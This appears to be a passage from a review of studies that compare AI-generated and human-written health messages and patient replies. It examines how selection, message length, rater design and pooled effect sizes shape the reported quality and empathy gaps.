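The choice of human writer can matter as much as the prompt. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health Message Generation*, Schmälzle and Wilcox (2022) tested whether a model could draft tweets about folic acid, a vitamin that helps prevent serious birth defects if women take it before and during early pregnancy. They trained GPT-2, an early and fairly small model, on 11,311 real tweets about folic acid. Then 129 students rated 30 of its tweets and 30 randomly chosen real ones. On quality, meaning how suitable a tweet was for increasing public knowledge, GPT-2's tweets averaged 3.57 out of 5 and the real tweets 3.30. On clarity, the averages were 3.58 and 3.34.

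A random tweet is a weak standard for comparison because anyone can write one, for any purpose. Schmälzle and Wilcox acknowledge that their design can't show that AI messages are better than human ones.

Lim and Schmälzle (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for health message generation*, tried to set a higher standard for the model. They compared tweets by Bloom, a larger open model, with the 30 most retweeted tweets about folic acid, half of which came from official sources, including the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The model's lead grew, with 109 students rating the quality of Bloom's tweets 3.65 and the real tweets 3.12, and 40 women aged 25 to 35 rating them 4.08 and 3.36.

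Bloom may have written better tweets than GPT-2. But the popular tweets also did no better than the random ones, which students at the same university had rated 3.30 on the same question. People share a tweet for many reasons, including who posted it, so retweets may be a poor guide to what raters like.

Professional health communicators are a more demanding comparison. *Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared ten COVID-19 vaccine messages from the CDC with ten by GPT-3. Each of 852 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, rated one message. Contrary to the researchers' prediction that the CDC's messages would do better, GPT-3's scored higher on perceived effectiveness and strength of argument, and people who read them reported a better opinion of vaccination. The result held in a repeat experiment among participants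 who saw no author label.

GPT-3's lead over the CDC was small. In the original experiment, the SMD was about 0.1 on all three measures, which means a random GPT-3 score had a 53% chance of being higher than a random CDC score. In the repeat, the SMD was between 0.2 and 0.33. The difference was clearest in the attitudes of unvaccinated people, whom a campaign most needs to reach. On a nine-point scale centred on zero, their attitude to vaccination averaged 0.50 after a GPT-3 message and −0.39 after a CDC message. Among vaccinated people, the averages were 3.61 and 3.46.

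GPT-3's messages may have been rated above the CDC's partly because some readers trusted the CDC's name when it appeared in them. One message told readers that "CDC and FDA continue to monitor the safety of all COVID-19 vaccines" (the FDA is the US drug regulator). For the repeat experiment, Karinshak and colleagues removed CDC links and hashtags from the messages, and GPT-3's still came out ahead. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the edits they describe don't cover mentions of the agency inside a sentence.

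The prompt that produced the most usable GPT-3 messages also contained two sample messages like those government health agencies publish, so the model was partly imitating the writers it was compared with.

Human writers did better in Hussain, Schmälzle and colleagues (2025), *Comparing AI and human-generated health messages in an Arabic cultural context*. Three of the researchers wrote road-safety slogans for billboards in the United Arab Emirates after studying existing campaigns there, and GPT-4 also wrote slogans for these billboards. The 186 raters, with an average age of 22, saw each slogan on a picture of a billboard in English and Arabic. They rated the human slogans clearer than GPT-4's (4.08 against 3.89 out of 5) and about equal in quality (4.12 against 4.04).

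Hussain and colleagues suggest that the human slogans used local expressions and had more emotional depth. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The study also didn't test GPT-4's Arabic, because a native speaker translated all the slogans.

### Who chose the texts

A model can produce hundreds of messages in minutes, so researchers have to choose which ones raters see. Karinshak and colleagues counted how many of GPT-3's messages were usable, meaning accurate, relevant and persuasive enough to send without editing. With a plain prompt, 4 of 30 were usable, and with two examples in the prompt, 16 of 52 were. A version of the model built to follow instructions produced 2 usable messages out of 10. One rejected message described a COVID-19 vaccine as a nasal spray. The researchers picked ten of the usable messages to represent the model's best work. They assumed that the CDC's messages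 were all of professional quality and didn't screen them this way.

GPT-2 needed even more supervision. Its output included the advice "Take 4 lbs of FA per day!", although the recommended daily dose of folic acid (FA) is 400 micrograms. An editor kept 30 of 60 GPT-2 tweets, rejecting copies of real tweets and false or risky advice. Nobody removed the weak tweets from the human set. Lim and Schmälzle also discarded tweets with clear errors and trimmed unfinished sentences.

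In the road-safety study, the selection of slogans favoured the human writers. The three researchers wrote 45 slogans and kept 15, whereas the raters saw all 15 that GPT-4 wrote. If the researchers' taste had matched the raters' perfectly, keeping the best third would have raised the human slogans' average rating by about 1.1 standard deviations. The real benefit was probably smaller, but it could easily be larger than the gap in clarity.

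| Study | Model | Human texts | Selection of the model's texts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schmälzle and Wilcox | GPT-2 | Random tweets | Editor kept 30 of 60 | Model slightly ahead |
| Lim and Schmälzle | Bloom | Most retweeted tweets | Researchers kept 30 of 60 | Model ahead |
| Karinshak and colleagues | GPT-3 | CDC messages | Researchers picked the ten best | Model slightly ahead |
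| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | One coach | Researchers picked some from several outputs | Coach ahead, then nearly level |
| Hussain and colleagues | GPT-4 | Best 15 of 45 by three researchers | None | People ahead on clarity, level on quality |

The model led in the three studies where its texts had been thoroughly screened and the human texts had no comparable screening for quality. Five studies can't prove that screening caused this, since they also differ in model, topic and human writer. The order of the studies in the table also matches the order in which the models appeared, apart from Bloom, but newer models seem unlikely to write worse.

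Ratings of messages that people have already screened are a fair test of what a campaign team could do with a model, and both Karinshak and colleagues and Schmälzle and Wilcox recommend that people check the drafts. These ratings are a poor guide to the quality of messages that an app sends without anyone reading them first.

### Theme and position

Xia, Song and Zhu (2025), in *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, compared messages written by humans and by GPT-4 about the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The messages drew on 17 themes from interviews with young Chinese women about their vaccination decisions. Sixty students in China rated how persuasive each message was on a single seven-point question.

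GPT-4 did significantly better on four themes: side effects, stigma, the example of admired groups, and doing what most people do. People did significantly better on one, the convenience of getting vaccinated. The other 12 showed no significant difference.

With 17 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, chance would produce about one false positive, and the human win (p = 0.036) could well be it. The evidence for GPT-4's wins is stronger, since three remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests and the fourth is borderline. But each theme seems to have had one message per writer, so GPT-4's win on side effects may only mean that it wrote one good paragraph about them.

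Xia and colleagues also included baseline messages, which did better than those by GPT-4 and the human writers on three themes: unofficial sources, scientific explanation, and giving both sides. The researchers suspect that obvious attempts to persuade put readers off when they expect objectivity. If so, asking any writer for a "persuasive" message on those themes may be a mistake.

*Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence* (Gullison and Fu, 2025) compared six real vaccine messages, most of them from health agencies, with ChatGPT's rewrites. ChatGPT was asked to make each message "more interesting" at about the same length. The 138 people who gave usable responses chose the more convincing message in each pair and rated how much more convincing it was. They preferred ChatGPT's version in four pairs and the original in two. On a scale from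 −5 to 5, ChatGPT's average lead was 0.11, which is not significant (p = 0.46).

ChatGPT's version averaged 0.79 in the four pairs where it came first and −1.21 in the two where it came second. Weighting the two positions equally gives an average of −0.21, slightly in favour of the originals. The pairs also differed in wording, so this isn't a proper correction, but position could account for all of ChatGPT's apparent lead. Gullison and Fu recommend that later studies vary the order.

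### Wider and newer evidence

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people (an SMD of 0.02). Chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation between results. The model, the topic and whether the model held a conversation jointly accounted for most of the rest, but that analysis is weak evidence because it had only 12 results to fit. Most of the studies were about politics or other subjects outside health, and two of the 12 results come from the vaccine experiments by Karinshak and colleagues.

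More recent health studies haven't found a clear advantage for models either. In *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification* (2026), medical professionals and patients' relatives scored Chinese texts about childhood asthma on 19 questions. The texts were meant to inform families, so they are only similar to behaviour-change messages. Professionals gave the AI texts an average of 76.2 points and published expert texts 73.0, while relatives gave them 68.8 and 64.2. The SMDs are about 0.2 and 0.3, and the difference among professionals was not statistically significant (p = 0.53).

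Some studies don't include human-written messages. In *Quality of AI-generated exercise awareness messages for older adults*, Bayala, Ouedraogo and colleagues (2026) judged messages by ChatGPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek against an international expert consensus on exercise. This is a better way to find bad advice, but it doesn't show whether a clinician would have written a better message.

The models in the table, GPT-2 to GPT-4, are all well out of date. Current models make far fewer of the errors that forced researchers to throw away half or more of the output, so screening should matter less. Tone and repetition are less certain to have improved, because they depend heavily on the prompt.

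### Average messages and best messages

Ratings of the road-safety slogans varied much less for GPT-4's than for the human ones. The standard deviation of the slogans' average quality scores was 0.14 for GPT-4 and 0.31 for the human writers. The human set often included both the best and the worst slogans. Ratings of GPT-2's folic acid tweets also varied less than those of the real ones (0.32 against 0.53).

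In a sample of 15 from a bell curve, the highest value is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest is equally far below it. For a sample of 30, the figure is 2.04. Applying these figures to the quality scores gives the following rough estimates.

| Texts | Average | Standard deviation | Estimated best | Estimated worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road safety, human | 4.12 | 0.31 | 4.66 | 3.58 |
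| Road safety, GPT-4 | 4.04 | 0.14 | 4.28 | 3.80 |
| Folic acid, human | 3.30 | 0.53 | 4.38 | 2.22 |
| Folic acid, GPT-2 | 3.57 | 0.32 | 4.22 | 2.92 |

In the folic acid study, GPT-2's tweets were rated higher on average than the human tweets, but the best human tweet probably scored higher than GPT-2's best. GPT-2's average was higher because it wrote few bad messages. The estimates of the best and worst scores assume a bell curve, which real scores follow only loosely, so they can't replace the actual scores.

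The relevant column depends on how the messages will be used. A health department that needs six billboards can test fifty slogans and print the best, so it should care about the top of the range and would do well to include human writers. An app that sends every message it writes should care about the bottom. *Smoking cessation message testing to inform app-based interventions for young adults* makes the related and reasonable assumption that a message with low ratings is unlikely to achieve much, but this is not one of its findings.

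Models' messages aren't always more consistent in quality than people's. The students' quality scores for Bloom's tweets varied more than those for the most retweeted tweets (0.42 against 0.33), perhaps because choosing tweets by retweets had already excluded the worst human ones. GPT-2's messages were consistent partly because an editor had deleted its failures. The best evidence that a model can be more consistent is for GPT-4, whose slogans were not edited in this way and whose prompts in Haag and colleagues' study were also more consistent than the clinicians'.

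Hussain and colleagues measured the emotional tone of the slogans with software that scores text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). GPT-4's slogans averaged 0.70, while the human slogans averaged 0.04 and varied more than twice as much. One human slogan warned drivers that "in a split second, you could ruin your future". GPT-4's consistently cheerful tone may suit a single billboard better than a whole campaign.

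### Repetition across many messages

Raters usually score messages one at a time, but someone with an exercise app may get several a week for months. Cox, Abdul and Ooi (2023), in *Prompting a Large Language Model to Generate Diverse Motivational Messages*, measured how much messages differ across a large set. They took 250 messages encouraging exercise from paid online writers and had GPT-4 write 250 under each of three prompts. Software turned every message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings lie close together, and the researchers averaged the distance between all possible pairs:

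diversity = sum of the distances between all pairs / number of pairs

For 250 messages there are 250 × 249 / 2 = 31,125 pairs.

| Writer and instructions | Diversity | Average length in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, each message prompted by a different short phrase | 6.90 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4, with the same phrases | 5.66 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4, asked to make the messages diverse | 4.29 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4, simply asked for 250 messages | 4.13 | 9.2 |

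Asking GPT-4 for variety hardly helped, but giving it 250 different starting points did. The human score is also partly due to the phrases. Cox's (2024) thesis, *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging*, explains that crowd writers also tend to repeat one another's ideas and describes how the phrases were developed to prevent this. Length probably explains part of the difference too, since a nine-word message has little room to be unusual.

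More diversity by this measure isn't always an improvement. When one of the phrases was "vice president of program development", the human writer ignored it and wrote that 30 minutes of exercise a day can change your life. GPT-4 advised readers to seek guidance from vice presidents of program development, and this odd message counts as more diverse. Cox and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate the messages, so they can't say whether the more varied sets were also more motivating.

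Schmälzle and Wilcox found no such shortfall. Their 30 GPT-2 tweets were about as similar to one another as the 30 real ones (similarity scores of 0.37 and 0.34). But the set was small, the model had been trained on thousands of human tweets, and the editor had removed the copies.

An app that writes each message for a new situation gives the model a new starting point each time, much as the phrases did, so the model should repeat itself less than GPT-4 did when it wrote 250 messages at once. Having raters read a model's texts and a person's in random order is a poor way to check this, because the human texts break up the model's repetition and boredom with one writer can lower the other's scores. A better test would have separate groups each read a month of messages from a single writer and rate the last ones as well as the first.

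## Blind ratings of replies to patients' questions

The gap between ratings of model-written and human-written messages is often close to zero for coaching and public-health messages, but tends to be much larger for replies to patients' questions. This could be because models in the reply studies usually write several times as much as the clinicians, and many of those clinicians were volunteers answering strangers.

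### ChatGPT against volunteers on Reddit

Only one of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed dates from 2023, and seven later ones also rated empathy with a single five-point question. For the 2023 study, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues couldn't use messages from clinics because ChatGPT did not meet US medical privacy rules. They used r/AskDocs instead, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members where anyone can post a medical question and moderators check the credentials of the professionals who reply.

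Researchers drew 195 questions at random from those a verified physician had answered in October 2022. In December, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they pasted each question into a new chat with GPT-3.5. Three clinicians from a team of five then compared each pair of replies without knowing who had written each one, for a total of 585 evaluations.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
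| Share of evaluations preferring the reply | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Average quality, 1 to 5 | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Replies of good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Average empathy, 1 to 5 | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Replies rated empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Average length in words | 211 | 52 |

The best-known result is that 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies had an average empathy rating of at least 4, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' (nine of 195). That ratio of nearly ten to one depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 3 ("moderately empathetic"), the figures are 85% and 20%, a ratio of a little over four to one. The 1.5-point gap between the average ratings is a steadier measure because it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

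Howcroft and colleagues convert that gap to an SMD of 1.91. They base it on the spread of three-rater averages, which is smaller than the spread of single ratings, as it was for the lay raters in Haag and colleagues' study. If the raters' scores correlated at about 0.5, the SMD for single ratings would be about 1.6, which is still very large.

The reply that raters preferred didn't always have the higher quality score. One person had run into a metal bar and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed the symptoms that should send them to an emergency room, and this reply scored 4.67 for quality against 4.33 for ChatGPT's. All three raters still preferred ChatGPT's reply, which scored 4.67 for empathy against the physician's 2.33. When someone asked about a cough that had lasted weeks, two of the three preferred the reply from the physician, who suggested that it might be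 mild asthma and that an inhaler could be worth trying.

The five raters were coauthors of the paper, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased them even though the replies were anonymous. The interval around the 78.6% (75.0% to 81.8%) assumes that the 585 evaluations were independent, although they came from five people. Nobody had tested the rating questions beforehand.

Later comparisons have also favored chatbots, at least on Reddit. Ruben and colleagues repeated the comparison with a large online sample, who rated the chatbot's replies higher on empathy and quality. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested newer models on ten criteria for health texts. At least 45% of ratings of the physicians' Reddit replies were negative on nine of the criteria. Over 90% of ratings were positive for Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine criteria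 and for GPT-5 on seven. Empathy was not among GPT-5's seven, so newer models aren't necessarily rated as more empathetic.

### What one pooled number can carry

The SMD of 0.87 that Howcroft and colleagues pooled from 13 studies has an interval of 0.54 to 1.20 and an I² of 97%. I² is the share of the variation between study results that goes beyond what chance would produce:

I² = (Q − (number of studies − 1)) / Q

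Q adds up how far each result lies from the average, counting precise studies more. If all 13 studies had measured the same underlying gap, Q would be about 12. Calculated from the published results, Q is about 386, so I² = (386 − 12) / 386 = 97%. Almost none of the disagreement between the studies comes from chance in which texts and raters each one included.

I² is only a proportion, so it doesn't show how far apart the studies are. For that, statisticians estimate the standard deviation of the true gaps, which here is about 0.57. They can then work out a prediction interval, the range in which the true gap in a new setting would probably fall. With a standard error of 0.17 for the average and a multiplier of 2.2 for 13 studies, it is:

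0.87 ± 2.2 × √(0.57² + 0.17²) = 0.87 ± 1.31, or −0.44 to 2.18

The interval from 0.54 to 1.20 shows the uncertainty in the studies' average. Predicting results for a particular group of clinicians and patients requires the wider interval, which means the chance that a model's reply seems more empathic than a clinician's could be between 38% and 94%. The 73% that Howcroft and colleagues quote is an average over very different situations, as some of the individual results show.

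| Human writers | SMD for empathy | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient relations officers answering complaints in Singapore | 2.08 | 1.27 to 2.88 |
| Physicians on Reddit | 1.91 | 1.67 to 2.15 |
| Reception nurses at an outpatient clinic in China | 0.79 | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| US clinic staff answering messages from their own patients | 0.48 | 0.16 to 0.80 |
| Neurologists answering questions about multiple sclerosis | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
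| US dermatologists answering their own patients | −0.99 | −1.52 to −0.46 |

The famous Reddit study is close to the top. A health service that quotes it as typical will expect too much.

Howcroft and colleagues describe dermatology as the exception because the two studies that favoured people were both about skin problems, but the subject may be a coincidence. In one, dermatologists chatted live with patients, and the model was not instructed to sound empathetic. In the other, dermatologists wrote to their own patients with the records to hand. Clinicians did this in only two of the 15 studies, shown in the fourth and last rows of the table, and both results are well below the average of 0.87. That is little evidence, but these two studies come closest to how a hospital would use a model.

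The second synthesis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies and found an SMD of 1.02, with an interval of 0.44 to 1.60 and an I² of 73%. Its search found no randomised trials. Howcroft and colleagues included one, from the Chinese outpatient clinic, but observers scored empathy from transcripts there too. At least three of the four studies are in both pools, so the larger figure doesn't independently confirm the smaller one.

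It is unclear which study was the fourth. The methods section lists the Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues, but the results section lists a study of bowel disease in which specialists and ChatGPT scored almost the same for empathy (3.95 and 3.98). Calculated from the SMDs in Howcroft and colleagues, the plain average of the four studies is 1.08 with the Reddit study and about 0.6 with the bowel disease study, so the 1.02 probably came from the list in the methods section. With only four studies, swapping this one reduces the average by nearly half.

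Both SMDs measure only empathy, and the replies rated more empathetic aren't always preferred overall. The two syntheses include the same Chinese study of questions about autism, in which ChatGPT's replies scored higher for empathy than physicians' (SMD 0.80). The raters, who were health professionals, still preferred the physicians' replies 47% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%, and preferred a second model's replies in the remaining cases. They also rated the physicians' replies slightly more useful.

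*Large language models versus healthcare professionals in providing medical information* (Jacobs, Oosterhoff and colleagues, 2026) took a broader view of quality and didn't pool results. Of the 20 studies it reviewed, 12 favoured the models, six had mixed results and two favoured the professionals. Only three used questions patients had sent through a health platform. Most of the rest used lists of frequently asked questions or questions physicians had made up, which are tidier than what patients write.

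### Dietitians, a physiotherapist and smaller gaps

Ayres, Nadery and Henfridsson (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses*, collected 100 nutrition questions that registered dietitians had answered on public websites and put them to ChatGPT-4o. Other dietitians rated the replies. The model's replies averaged 4.48 out of 5 for quality and 4.62 for empathy, while the original dietitians' replies averaged 2.56 and 3.21. For quality, 96% of the model's replies scored at least 4, compared with 3% of the dietitians'.

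To reduce the unpaid raters' workload, the researchers had four of them read only the model's replies and the other four only the dietitians'. Any difference in strictness between the two groups would therefore affect the rating gap. This could matter considerably, since Hofer and colleagues found that differences between raters accounted for more than half the variation in their professionalism scores. A difference in strictness is unlikely to explain a gap of almost two points, but the size of the gap isn't reliable.

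The model's replies were also harder to read on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher is easier: 46 against 53 for the dietitians, with 60 as the recommended minimum for the public. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which gives a US school grade, both groups came out at about grade 10. The two formulas use the same two ingredients in different proportions:

Reading Ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

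Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.6

ChatGPT wrote shorter sentences (13.8 words against 17.6) but used longer words (1.73 syllables against 1.60). On the first formula, the longer words lower its score by 11 points and the shorter sentences raise it by only 4. On the second, the two effects cancel out. "Harder to read" is a fair description of its vocabulary, and an instruction to use plain words might well fix that. Both groups wrote above the sixth-to-eighth-grade level that US health agencies recommend.

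*User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Germany in which 224 people rated two replies to one question from a health forum. Everyone first saw a physiotherapist's reply of about 55 words, which advised a back-care programme. They then saw ChatGPT-4's reply of about 290 words, which had numbered sections and instructions for individual exercises. The physiotherapist's reply had a median score of 2.6 for empathy and 3.1 for comprehensibility, and ChatGPT's had 4.4 for both.

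Ayers and colleagues had five raters and 195 pairs of texts, while Schulz and colleagues had 224 raters and a single pair. The German study by Schulz and colleagues is therefore precise evidence that people liked one text better than the other, but it is almost no evidence about physiotherapists in general, because another physiotherapist, or the same one on a quieter day, might have written a longer reply.

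Other comparisons have found much smaller gaps. In *DiaGuide-LLM*, patients and health professionals rated answers about diabetes. GPT-4o had a statistically significant lead in knowledge, empathy and helpfulness, but the effects were small and the median score was 4 for both kinds of writer on all three. In *MedBot vs RealDoc*, four physicians rated replies to 103 queries about rare diseases. GPT-4 and the human physicians had the same median scores for correctness, relevance and comprehensibility, and GPT-4 was one point ahead on empathy. BioMistral 7B, a small open model built for medicine, had the lowest average on every scale, so one chatbot's lead doesn't extend to every model a hospital can afford to run.

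### Professionalism and tone

Few studies of replies measure professionalism. The best is *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026), a Danish study of online cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients work through exercises on a website and a therapist answers their written messages. The researchers wrote five messages from invented patients with persistent physical symptoms. Four psychologists and an open model, Llama 3.1, replied to them, and 54 clinicians with relevant experience rated the replies from 1 to 5.

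| Scale | Llama 3.1 | Therapists | Reported effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professionalism | 4.25 | 4.11 | 0.24 |
| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 | 0.06 |
| Adherence to the treatment programme | 4.13 | 4.13 | 0.03 |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 | 0.13, therapists ahead |

In the Danish study, the gap in professionalism was 0.14 points on a scale with a range of four points, or 3.5% of the range. In Haag and colleagues' Salzburg study, GPT-4 led clinicians by 1.12 points on a scale with a range of six points, or 19% of the range.

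The Danish comparison was a hard test for the model. The therapists were writing in their own field, could spend up to 30 minutes on each message, and spent a median of 18. Their replies were about as long as the model's (a median of 1,587 characters against 1,674). The researchers always used the model's first output. However, a translator had put the therapists' replies into English, which may have made them slightly less polished.

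Blinding was only partly successful, since the raters correctly identified 79% of the therapists' replies and 63% of the model's. In their comments, they described the model's replies as polished but generic, and sometimes too empathetic. A therapist may need to challenge a patient, which a reply that only sounds kind can fail to do. Raters had no obvious way to penalize this omission when scoring the statement "The response is professional."

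Schulz and colleagues asked participants how respectfully each reply was worded. About 73% scored ChatGPT higher and 3% scored the physiotherapist higher, with median scores of 5 and 3 respectively. The physiotherapist's reply was 55 words of neutral advice and not disrespectful, so raters may have taken its brevity for rudeness. Ruben and colleagues found a similar pattern when they coded the wording of the Reddit replies. The physicians' replies seemed more hurried and directive, and had less praise for people who had sought help.

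*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* offers a contrast because the raters were physicians with difficult clinical questions of their own. Their median rating for whether a report was "professionally written" was 5 for human experts and 4 for the models (p = 0.063). The human reports also did better on clarity. These ratings are weak evidence about patient messages, since physicians asking colleagues for information are a different audience, but models evidently don't lead in professional writing in every setting.

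### How much of the gap is length

*Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* (Yong, Tung and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed data on length. The researchers had GPT-4 answer 19 complaints that patients had emailed to a Singapore hospital, and compared its replies with the ones the hospital's patient relations staff had sent. The prompt limited GPT-4 to 250 words, or 350 for complex cases. Its replies averaged 238 words, and the staff's averaged 76. The 188 raters, most of them health care workers, scored both sets of replies on four ten-point scales. GPT-4's median was 8 on every scale, while the staff's was 4 for empathy and 5 for the other three. For each complaint, between 79% and 97% of raters preferred GPT-4's reply.

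Across all replies, each extra word was associated with a score 0.015 to 0.019 points higher, depending on the scale. ChatGPT's replies were 162 words longer on average, so length would predict a lead of 2.4 to 3.1 points. The actual gap between the medians is 3 points on three scales and 4 on empathy. By this calculation, length explains most or all of the gap.

The calculation is close to circular, however. The replies form two clusters, short ones with scores around 5 and long ones with scores around 8. A straight line through both has to rise by about 3 points over 162 words, or 0.0185 per word, even if length makes no difference within either cluster. Multiplying that slope by 162 therefore gives the same 3-point gap between the clusters.

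Longer replies from staff scored higher, but length made no detectable difference to ChatGPT's scores on any scale. Yong and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap between the two writers' scores came from word count. Their estimate was about 0.7 to 0.8 points on appropriateness, quality and satisfaction, or about a quarter of the gap.

One 195-word staff reply had medians of 6, higher than the other staff replies, but ChatGPT's reply to the same complaint had medians of 8. Six ChatGPT replies of 181 to 212 words also outscored it. This suggests that something besides length affects the ratings, though a single staff reply is weak evidence.

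Other researchers found the same pattern. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, satisfaction averaged 3.96 out of 5 with AI replies and 3.05 with clinicians' replies, which were about a sixth as long. Length predicted satisfaction with the clinicians' replies but not with the AI's. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, the specialists' replies had a median length of 47 words, and length was again linked to quality ratings mainly among the human replies.

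Yong and colleagues suggest that a reply needs a minimum length to satisfy people, after which extra words add little. Nearly all of the model's replies exceed that length, but many of the clinicians' do not. Another explanation, which could also be true, is that busy people have usually taken more trouble over a reply when it is long, so length goes with care. A model produces 250 words as easily as 50, so the length of its reply doesn't indicate care. If this explanation is right, asking staff to pad their replies would achieve little.

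Ayers and colleagues tried to rule out length as an explanation by looking only at the longer physician replies. ChatGPT won 79% of evaluations overall, 71% against physician replies above the median length, and 62% against the longest quarter. Its lead shrank as the physicians wrote more, but this check doesn't rule out length, because the longest quarter began at 62 words while three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168.

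Comparisons of replies with more similar lengths would be better evidence, and they disagree.

| Study | Human length | Model length | Ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schulz and colleagues | 55 words | 290 words | Model far ahead |
| Yong and colleagues | 76 words | 238 words | Model far ahead |
| Ayres and colleagues (dietitians) | 241 words | 265 words | Model far ahead, but separate raters |
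| Lamm and colleagues | 1,587 characters | 1,674 characters | Nearly level |

Another approach is to shorten the model's replies. In one study included by Howcroft and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote full and brief replies to questions about breast reconstruction. The full replies scored significantly higher for empathy than those of the surgeons and their staff, but the brief ones did not (p = 0.125). The study was small, so it may have missed a real advantage for the brief replies.

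Patients can also find replies too long. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers about weight-loss surgery from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as the ideal. The physicians' answers averaged 2.4 and the model's averaged 3.4, so the model's were slightly closer to the ideal.

Length probably explains part of the gap, especially where clinicians wrote a sentence or two, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it, and its share is uncertain. The Danish researchers asked the therapists and the model for replies of the same length, but in the studies with the largest gaps, people had written their replies before the research began.

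### Whether the human replies were a fair comparison

The human replies were shorter partly because of who wrote them. The physicians on Reddit were volunteers, and one of them answered the question about bleach in an eye in three sentences, starting with "Sounds like you will be fine." ChatGPT explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, as a physician whose job was to write the best possible answer presumably would have. Ayres and colleagues make the same point about their dietitians, who wrote brief, informal answers for a website and did not expect anyone to grade them.

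Staff can also be at a disadvantage in these ratings because they can report only what has happened, and sometimes no action has been taken. In one complaint from Singapore, a patient objected to the "death stare" of a clerk at a clinic. The hospital replied that the manager had counselled the clerk. ChatGPT wrote the same at greater length and added that the patient's voice "has initiated change". The published prompt contains only the complaint, so ChatGPT made this up unless the researchers also told it what the hospital had done.

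When people write specifically for a study, with time and a clear task, the results are less one-sided. The Danish therapists received nearly the same ratings as the model. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT at giving advice on medicines, with shorter replies (a median of 77 words against 186). However, the raters in that study recognised 209 of 210 chatbot replies as AI, so any prejudice against machines could have affected their judgement.

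More effort doesn't guarantee that people's replies will be rated as highly as a model's. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had six senior UK diabetes clinicians answer questions about invented patients' glucose readings. The model, GPT-5.1, had a summary of the readings and passages from clinical guidelines. Clinicians who didn't know the source rated the model's replies 4.37 out of 5 and their colleagues' 3.58. The model's replies were longer, but the gap remained after adjusting for word count. The clinicians answered 24 questions each and may have tired. Even so, this study is the strongest evidence that the model's advantage isn't only due to doctors replying under poor conditions.

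Defenders of the Reddit comparison have a good reply to the complaint that it is unfair, which is that patients actually receive hurried answers. Howick (2025), in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, argues that health systems have made empathy "nearly impossible" by loading doctors with paperwork, which takes about a third of their time. On this view, the brevity of the human replies accurately reflects health care. But Howick, a coauthor of Howcroft and colleagues' review, overstates the evidence by describing the ratings as validated, when this is true of only one of the 15 studies.

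The argument holds for only some of the studies. The Singapore hospital actually sent those 76-word replies, so the comparison shows what complainants would have received with and without the model. Clinic patients don't get their answers from Reddit volunteers, and a clinic that already answers its messages carefully can't infer much from volunteers who did not.

The right comparison also depends on the question. Hurried replies are a poor test of whether models write better than clinicians can. For a hospital deciding what to send next month, they are the right test, provided that its own staff wrote them. The hospital can't simply tell its staff to write like the Danish therapists, who took 18 minutes per reply. Ayers and colleagues cite an estimate that each patient message adds 2.3 minutes of work in the record system, about an eighth of that time. Coming nearly level with the therapists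 is therefore a considerable achievement for a model.

Hospitals can also have physicians revise AI drafts. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated the empathy of written explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of ratings were 4 or higher when physicians revised an AI draft, compared with 43% when a physician wrote alone and 42% when AI did. The explanations were for invented scenarios, and an intensive care physician would have to find the time to revise each one.

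## Ratings when readers are told who wrote the message

Unlike a blind rater, a patient usually sees a sender's name, and some health systems add a notice that AI helped with the message. To measure the effect of such a notice, researchers randomly assign people to see the same text under different author labels. Any difference in average scores beyond chance then comes from the label.

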